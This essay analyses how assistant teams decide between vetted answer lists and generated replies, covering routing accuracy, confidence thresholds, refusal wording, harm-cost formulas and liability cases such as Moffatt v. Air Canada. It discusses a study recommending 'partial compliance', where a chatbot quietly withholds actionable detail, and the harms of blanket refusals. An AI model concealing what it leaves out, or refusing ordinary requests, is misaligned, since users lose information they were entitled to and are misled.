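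The generation was also very restricted. Software checked every message before the model received it, as well as the model's replies. If a message suggested a risk of self-harm, the software sent the user to a page of helplines instead of passing the message on. The trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a plan to do so. All the researchers worked for Woebot Health, and the models are long obsolete. The trial is decent evidence that a company can add generated wording to a vetted programme without upsetting its users, but it doesn't show how safe an open chatbot would be.

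A smaller experiment suggests that people like generation mainly because it can answer things the script can't. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) compares two versions of Lilobot, a chatbot that plays a bullied child so that new volunteers at a Dutch children's helpline can practise. The original matches each message to an intent and picks one of four prewritten replies, or uses a stock line such as "I want you to call my school" if it finds no match. In the new version, a language model identifies the intent and writes a reply modelled on those four, or makes one up if there is no match.

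When four people rated individual replies without knowing their source, the human-written ones averaged 6.28 out of 7 and the generated ones 6.30. But when 37 adults talked to both versions, they found the generative one more believable and liked it better. There was weaker evidence that they found it more engaging. Since the written replies were as good as the generated ones when they fitted the conversation, the stock lines probably caused much of the difference. The experiment can't confirm this, because Al Owayyed and colleagues changed three parts of the system at once.

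Other comparisons are less favourable to generation. In *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026) had 18 adults in Singapore talk about exercise with a language model, a newly trained human coach and a scripted chatbot. An expert judged that the model followed the coaching method more closely than the script did, but the participants' ratings did not differ significantly. They described the model as personal and fluid but sometimes long-winded, and the script as efficient but shallow. With so few participants, the study could have detected only a large difference.

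For some features, results matter more than satisfaction. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies of depression and anxiety. Scripted chatbots had a small effect on depression, of 0.27 standard deviations. The estimate for language models was higher, at 0.41, but its margin of error ran from −0.73 to 1.55, which includes both serious harm and very large benefit. These results don't show whether scripted chatbots work better or worse than language models.

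The scripted chatbot in *Self-initiated humour protocol*, a pilot study, could not produce anything toxic, but several participants said they would have preferred a language model because it could hold an open conversation. A very small number also didn't find the chatbot's jokes funny. A language model would have allowed open conversation, but its jokes would not necessarily have been funnier.

### How people react to a refusal

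When a vetted list has no answer, the wording of the fallback makes a large difference. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 American adults to rate eight prewritten replies each, on scales from 1 to 7, to questions such as a request for classic jokes. They gave each participant a motive to imagine, either innocent, such as compiling a coffee-table book, or malicious, such as finding material to offend people.

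| Type of reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Vague, general answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

The imagined motive had almost no effect on satisfaction. People disliked being refused whether or not the refusal was justified, which helps explain why product teams feel pressure to answer everything.

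Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answer, which they call partial compliance. It gives general information and leaves out anything the user could act on, without telling them so. This may be sensible when someone might misuse the details, but it is a poor fallback for first aid. A parent who gets a few general remarks about choking may think there is no other advice, when they need to be told to call an ambulance. For first aid, a team should accept the lower rating and be open about what the assistant can't answer.

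The experiment also leaves out admissions of not knowing, the reply a vetted feature would give most often. "I don't have a checked answer to that" implies nothing bad about the person who asked, so it might annoy people less than a refusal on safety grounds. But the participants only imagined needing an answer, and someone with a sick child would presumably be much more frustrated.

For people in distress, a stock reply can feel like rejection. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) discusses chatbots that respond warmly until a safety rule takes effect, then switch to a line such as "I can't continue this conversation" or a helpline number. It quotes users who found this "arbitrary" and "unsettling", and argues that an abrupt refusal can leave a vulnerable person more isolated. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens, so it doesn't justify dropping the helpline number,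 though it does give a reason to keep talking to the person after providing it.

### Where people go instead

Refusing to answer is safe only if the person then does something safer. Let s be the share of refused users who look elsewhere, h the chance that what they find harms them, and u the chance of harm to those who give up. The risk from refusing is then

s × h + (1 − s) × u

and a refusal is better than a generated answer only if this is lower than the risk from the generated answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the generated answer would harm 2 people in 1,000, that 80% of refused users turn to a forum that harms 4 in 1,000, and that 5 in 1,000 of the rest come to harm because they do nothing. Refusing then harms 4.2 people in 1,000, more than twice as many as answering. If the 80% call a nurse whose advice harms only 0.5 in 1,000, refusing harms 1.4.

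The share who look elsewhere can be large, judging by how people reacted to American laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages. Many leading sites responded to the laws by blocking whole states. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked individuals' browsing and found that about half of the time people had spent on the top sites was on ones that ignored the laws. Of the time spent on sites that did restrict access, 60% continued through VPNs, which disguise where a user is, 20% moved to sites that ignored the laws, and 20% stopped. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* found a similar pattern in search data. Three months after a law passed, searches for a major site that complied had fallen by about 51%, while searches for a major site that didn't had risen by 48.1%.

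People looking for pornography know what they want and where else to find it, so these figures can't be applied directly to a voice assistant. A child who isn't given a joke will probably ask for something else. Someone worried about a lump is more likely to keep looking, and can ask a general chatbot within seconds. Zheng and colleagues' participants said they would be much less willing to return after a flat refusal, but nobody tracked where they went.

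A team could test this on its own feature by randomly giving some users with non-urgent questions a plain refusal and others a refusal with a link to a good health page, then asking both groups the next day what they did. If most of the first group went to a forum and most of the second read the page, the team would know that the link was worth adding and how much harm the plain refusal might have been causing.

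## Which requests should be routed to vetted content, and how?

A link to a good health page can help a user only if the router matches the question to it. If the router misses the question, a model may write an unchecked answer even though the team has a checked one. The router can also match a different question to the page, which gives the user a checked answer to something they didn't ask. Both errors are reasons against using an allowlist, and a team can estimate how often they would occur before building one.

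### From request to answer

*KumbhDoot* (Sakalkar, Singh and Raskar, 2026) describes an assistant for pilgrims at the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu gathering that brings tens of millions of people to one part of India. The assistant answers from records the organisers have approved, such as bathing dates and the locations of medical facilities, and calls a language model only when those records aren't enough.

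The software corrects common speech-recognition errors and looks for emergency phrases. If it finds one, it replies from fixed rules straight away. Otherwise it detects the intent. The designers labelled about 520 example questions, in English, Hindi and Marathi, with one of 26 intents each. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, processes these examples in advance and each new message as it arrives. If φ(q) is the list for message q and eᵢ is the list for example i, the router looks for the example with the highest score

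sᵢ = φ(q) · eᵢ

and gives the message that example's intent. The encoder scales the lists so that this score is their cosine similarity.

The assistant then searches the approved records on that subject. If its confidence in the result meets a threshold and the question is simple, ordinary code turns the record into an answer. Otherwise, a language model answers and may use only the records the search found. Software deletes any citation to a record outside that set, which removes invented sources but not false statements attached to real ones.

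In Sakalkar and colleagues' published procedure, the software looks for a stored answer to a similar earlier question before it checks for emergency phrases. Someone who writes "where is the nearest hospital, my father has collapsed" might therefore get directions when he needs an ambulance. Checking for emergencies first would be safer. The copy of the records on each phone also doesn't update live yet, so a phone could keep giving an answer that the organisers have withdrawn. Sakalkar and colleagues have not yet run a controlled evaluation, so nobody knows how often either problem would occur.

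A challenge feature can be simpler. Once the router recognises the intent, the software leaves out items that are unsuitable for the youngest likely listener or that the household has already heard. It picks one of the rest and reads it out word for word. The fallback is mainly for requests whose intent is unclear. If a child says "give me something hard", the assistant can ask, "Do you want a challenge or a quiz?"

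### Classifiers, language models and scripts

Commercial assistants have long detected intents with a classifier, a small model trained on labelled requests to assign each intent a probability. The newer method gives a language model the list of intents and asks which one fits. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) describes a smart-home system whose routing model is instructed to reply with exactly one of four words, such as ACTUATE for a command to turn on a lamp. A model used this way can choose the wrong route, but the user never hears text it wrote.

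In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared the two methods. They trained RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on thousands of labelled requests. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, only the names of the intents. One test used questions about flights. The other covered 150 intents and included 1,000 out-of-scope requests, which fitted none of them.

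| | RoBERTa, trained | Claude Haiku, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Flight questions routed correctly | 95.9% | 84.1% |
| In-scope requests routed correctly (150 intents) | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Out-of-scope requests recognised | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Typical time per request | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |
| Fee per 1,000 requests | none | $0.25 |

RoBERTa sent 419 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests to a feature, compared with 144 for Claude. But the published scores imply that Claude rejected about 160 of the 4,500 valid requests, and RoBERTa only about 11. The difference hardly matters for jokes, but for first aid Claude's errors are usually preferable, because a rejected request still gets the fallback, while a confident answer to the wrong question may mislead someone.

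Adding a feature is also easier with a language model. RoBERTa scored zero on intents it hadn't trained on, while Claude needed only a new list of names and got about 94% right. But if an assistant receives 100 million requests a day, Claude would cost $25,000 a day at the listed price and make every user wait about a second longer.

A hybrid router avoids most of that overhead. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa et al., 2025) tests a design in which a small classifier handles ordinary requests. If a request seems too unlike the training examples, a language model either picks one of the classifier's three best guesses or rejects all three. The language model was trained on each request twice, once with the right intent among the options and once without it, so it could learn to reject them all without real out-of-scope requests.

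When the language model handled every real request to a company's dialogue system, this training raised the share of out-of-scope requests it recognised from 40% to 70%, but only about half of the requests it rejected were out of scope. The model, Llama 3.1-8B, is small and dated, but the result shows that a language model isn't automatically a good router. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) notes that earlier studies disagree on whether language models beat trained classifiers. The number of labelled examples probably explains some of the disagreement.

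Larger models make routing errors too. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for Islamic subjects, reports that GPT-5 classified 89.3% of questions correctly without task-specific training, while the system's own hybrid router classified 90.1% correctly. A routing error can be serious there, because a question about dividing an inheritance needs exact arithmetic but may be sent to a model that writes freely.

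Scripted dialogue rules offer a third method. NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lets developers write "flows", scripts for parts of a conversation. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) explain that a language model first sums up the user's message in a short phrase, guided by the developer's examples. If the phrase matches a flow, that flow determines the next step; otherwise, the model does. In either case, the model normally writes the reply.

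Those defaults suit a general chatbot better than an allowlist. A team with vetted answers needs a flow that returns stored text and a chosen destination for unmatched requests. NVIDIA's *Configuration File Reference* lists settings for this, including a similarity threshold and a fallback intent, but the threshold is empty by default. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, the dialogue rules act after the software has determined the intent, so they can't correct a routing error. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety.

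### Setting the threshold

A confidence score means little until someone has compared it with real requests. The backup router in *Fanar-Sadiq*, for example, computes

confidence = (sim₁ − sim₂)/2 + 0.5

where sim₁ and sim₂ are the request's similarities to the two closest intents. A request that scores 0.80 and 0.78 gets a confidence of 0.51, although it clearly belongs to one of the two. A request that scores 0.30 and 0.05 gets 0.625, although it resembles neither. The formula tests whether the router can tell two intents apart. To catch out-of-scope requests, a team would also need a minimum value for sim₁.

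Thresholds don't transfer between models either. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) used confidence to decide when a model should look something up, and the same threshold filtered out almost nothing for OpenAI's model but a great deal for Google's. A team that changes its routing model therefore has to set the threshold again.

Setting a routing threshold also takes many examples. *RouteNLP* (2026) describes thresholds based on 500 examples per task, with a target of at most 5% bad answers getting through. The measured rate was 4.2%, but the uncertainty range was 2.5% to 6.6%, which extends above the target. The method's guarantee also assumes that future requests resemble the examples, and a school holiday or a viral video can change what people ask overnight. Exact wording matters too, as when Google withdrew its liver-test summaries for two phrasings but not for others.

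When the router is unsure, the cautious choice depends on the feature. *ComplianceGate* (2026) describes a router for regulated industries that treats a query as complex and sensitive whenever its confidence is below 80%. A medical feature could similarly treat a doubtful message as urgent. But an assistant that did this for every feature would keep interrupting people with unnecessary warnings.

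Many inputs that fall below an assistant's confidence threshold aren't requests. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. About 6% to 7% of inputs fell below its threshold. Of 3,030 distinct examples, 71% were accidental, such as speech from a television, and 24% were requests the watch could have handled. Only 3% were clear requests for something it didn't offer. It would have been wrong to reply "I don't have a checked answer to that" to nearly all of them.

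The study counts each wording once, so these shares don't show how often each case occurred. Schneider and colleagues also found that simple classifiers separated real requests from accidental ones better and several times faster than three small language models did. One of the language models treated nearly every input as a request. The researchers did not test large models, which may do better but would be expensive to run every time a television makes noise.

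### When the conversation changes direction

The router has to examine every message. Suppose a user halfway through a set of stretches says, "My chest feels tight." If the router chose a feature only at the start, the assistant will respond with the next stretch. The router also needs the conversation history, because a request like "another one" is unclear without it. One solution is to check each message on its own for emergencies and use the recent conversation only to choose among ordinary features.

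*Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ten models notice a change of topic. The researchers joined unrelated conversations and asked the models at each turn whether the user had changed topic and which earlier turns were still relevant. They scored detection from 0 to 1, with penalties for misses and false alarms. In question-and-answer conversations, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.97 and GPT-4o scored 0.70. In casual chat, the best score without a cue phrase was 0.81, from GPT-4o mini, but that model marked earlier turns as relevant at every change of topic. Most models also did worse when the change came later.

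Carrying old details forward can be dangerous in medicine, because an assistant could give a mother an adult dose for her toddler's headache if she had first asked about her own. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably better at this. But *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that accuracy on school maths problems fell steadily as users made more changes, even with GPT-5.5.

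People also change their minds and then change them back. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests models on matched conversations in which a user considers the same change and either accepts or rejects it, so a model can't do well just by following whatever the user mentioned last. A product team could test its router the same way.

The hardest case is a general question that becomes personal. A vetted page suits "How do I bring down a fever?", but it may no longer be safe if the parent adds "she's five weeks old". The team should list the details that rule out a general answer, such as a young baby's age, a pregnancy or a current medication, and decide in advance where to route requests that mention each one.

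### A decision rule for one intent

Let N be the number of requests a day for an intent, and r the share of them that the router catches. The chance that an answer does harm is g if a model generates it and v if it comes from the list, and H is the average cost of a harm. The list has coverage c, and each unanswered request costs U. A share s of the answers are stale, at a cost of S each. M is the daily cost of other requests that the router sends to the list by mistake, and K is the daily cost of upkeep. The team should curate if

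N·r·(g − v)·H > N·r·[(1 − c)·U + s·S] + M + K

The left side is the value of the harm that the list prevents. Here is an invented example with a million challenge requests a day and a router that catches 95% of them:

| | Requests a day | Harm rate | Harmful answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a list | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| With a list, caught by the router | 950,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
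| With a list, missed by the router | 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |

The list cuts harmful answers from ten a day to about 0.6, and most of the remaining harm comes from requests the router misses. A team at this point will gain little from rechecking its challenges, however carefully.

Suppose the assistant also receives 100 million other requests a day and sends 0.1% of them to the challenge list. Then 100,000 people a day get the wrong feature, and they make up almost one in ten of those who hear a challenge. Rodrigues and Vas's test found a similar rate. Claude sent 14.4% of out-of-scope requests to one of 150 intents, which averages about 0.1% per intent. The rate is also hard to verify, because even 500 tests without an error can't rule out a rate of 0.6%, which would affect 600,000 people a day.

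Suppose that each misrouted or unanswered request causes annoyance worth five cents, coverage is 98%, one answer in 1,000 is stale at a cost of ten cents, and upkeep costs $200 a day. The total is about $6,200 a day, of which $5,000 comes from misrouting. Since the list prevents 9.4 harms a day, it is worth having if the average harm costs more than about $660. A child's electric shock could easily cost more than that, but a tasteless joke would not. If the team cut misrouting to 0.01%, that threshold would fall to about $190.

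A lower threshold would catch more challenge requests but misroute more other requests. If it raised r from 95% to 99% and doubled the misrouting, the assistant would send about 250,000 more people to the wrong feature for each harm it prevented. A check on the generator's output would probably be better. Whenever a draft tells the user to do something physical as a game, software could replace it with an item from the list. If this caught 80% of the harmful drafts, harm from missed requests would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 a day without extra misrouting.

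The rule leaves out several things that could change the result:

- It assumes that missed requests are as safe to answer as the rest. They may be riskier, because a router is more likely to misunderstand a very young child or someone in distress.
- It assumes that the fallback doesn't generate an answer. If it does, the list prevents harm only on the requests it covers, so the saving falls to N·r·c·(g − v)·H. If the assistant refuses, U has to include any harm that people come to elsewhere.
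- It ignores users who get a safe answer but would have enjoyed a generated one more.
- It uses an average for H, which can hide a small chance of a death among many minor injuries.
- It adds up costs that different people bear. Whether 250,000 moments of irritation outweigh one injured child is a moral question, and the five cents in the example only conceals it.

The team should also count a stale answer that injures someone under either v or S, but not both.

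### Applying the rule

When a user simply asks for a joke, H is low, so the list prevents little harm. But it has few drawbacks, since it covers nearly all such requests and few of its answers go stale. A list is therefore a sensible default, especially for children, provided the router doesn't send it many unrelated requests. A request for a joke on a particular subject should go to a model.

Games vary more. Quiz questions are reusable and easy to check, so they belong on a list. In make-believe the child can say anything, so coverage is close to zero, and U is high because a refusal ends the game. A model with good filters is the better choice there, unless the team can't control what the model says to a small child over a long conversation.

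General medical facts have a high H and can do serious harm when they are out of date. A team should start with common questions for which a mistake could be serious and one answer suits nearly everyone, such as how to cool a burn. Current models are fairly safe on much general health information, so there is less reason to vet answers to questions such as what the spleen does. If the list has no answer, letting a model answer from approved pages is usually better than giving no answer, as long as the emergency check comes first.

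An allowlist may not prevent any harm when users ask for personal medical advice. A vetted page that ignores the user's operation or medication can be more dangerous than a generated answer that takes them into account, in which case g − v is negative. The list also covers these requests poorly. They should go to a clinician or to a model that asks about the patient, though fixed text still suits the helpline number and the instruction to call an ambulance.

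### What the platforms advise

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells developers that returning validated material, where possible, "can be safer than returning novel generated content". In its example, which uses the same idea as a vetted list, a company routes a customer's question to the best-matching support article instead of having a model answer from scratch.

Apple's advice sounds similar but applies to prompts rather than answers. In Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), an engineer recommends letting people choose from a list of built-in prompts, so that the developer has "complete control over the prompts". The model still writes each answer. A child who taps "Give me an indoor challenge" can't steer the model with an odd request, and the developer can test that prompt thousands of times, but nobody reviews the generated challenge before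 the child sees it.

The same talk does warn developers not to rely on the model for facts. The model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a phone, wrongly described a plain bagel as having many toppings. The speakers say this error might be funny in a bakery game, but that made-up facts are a serious risk in instructions. They suggest putting verified information into the prompt and fact-checking the output. Apple also reminds developers that they are still responsible for their apps, even with Apple's built-in filters.

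### Who is responsible for the answer?

A company's legal position may depend on whether it wrote the words, quoted them or had a model generate them. In Canada, the Civil Resolution Tribunal gave that distinction little weight in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the airline's web page, it gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused.

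Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The chatbot had linked to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A link to vetted text may therefore not excuse a wrong answer above it. But the decision has limits. The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today points out. Air Canada also never explained how its chatbot worked, so the wrong answer may have come from a script that someone at the company wrote. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, treats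 the case as a small step beyond earlier decisions about pre-programmed tools.

Who supplied the words matters more in American law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect text that a company writes itself, but a user injured by a mistake in that text still has to establish a legal claim, such as negligence. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But that publisher had not written the book, so a company that writes its own first-aid answers may be in a weaker position.

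Section 230 usually covers quoted web text, but a 2024 federal appeals court ruling, Anderson v. TikTok, weakened that protection in some states. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking challenge to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so section 230 didn't protect it. The court suggested that the result might have been different if she had searched for the video. Livdahl's daughter did ask Alexa for a challenge, but Alexa chose the one passage she heard, so it is hard to say how a court would have ruled.

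The law is least settled for generated text. A model learns from other people's writing, but the company's system composes the sentence, so it is hard to argue that someone else provided it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no appeals court ruling. The lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical answers may give courts another chance to decide the question.

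These rules can discourage checking. Amazon might have had a better defence for the penny passage, which nobody there had read, than for a dangerous challenge written by its own staff. But a team that vets its answers is much less likely to injure anyone, and its review records would help show that it took reasonable care.

### When to retire a list

As models improve, g falls and a list prevents less harm. Rearranging the decision rule gives the generated harm rate at which the list stops being worthwhile:

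g* = v + [(1 − c)·U + s·S + (M + K)/(N·r)] / H

With the costs in the challenge example and an average harm of $10,000, g* is about 1 in 1.3 million, so the generator's harm rate would have to fall to about a thirteenth of its original level. To show this by testing alone, the team would need about four million consecutive tests without a harmful answer. It should compare g* with the upper bound on the harm rate, not the best estimate, and make a separate comparison for children.

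Better models also make better routers, so a list comes with fewer misrouted requests. If misrouting fell to 0.01%, g* would drop to about 1 in 3.5 million. A team should therefore update its router before concluding that a new model has made its list obsolete.

The team can collect the evidence safely by having the new model answer real requests without showing its answers to users. Reviewers can then compare those answers with the list's. If the model does well enough, the team can switch a small share of adult users to it first and keep the list as a fallback. Jokes are a good place to start because mistakes do little harm. Challenges should probably come last, because even a well-written challenge can be dangerous in a room the model can't see.

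The decision also needs a review date. Apple recommends a standing set of tests to detect improvements and regressions when a developer changes the prompts or Apple updates the model. The rise in high-risk health conversations across several versions of ChatGPT suggests that regressions do happen. A team that retires a list should keep the items and the reviewers' notes so it can restore the list the same day if test results get worse.
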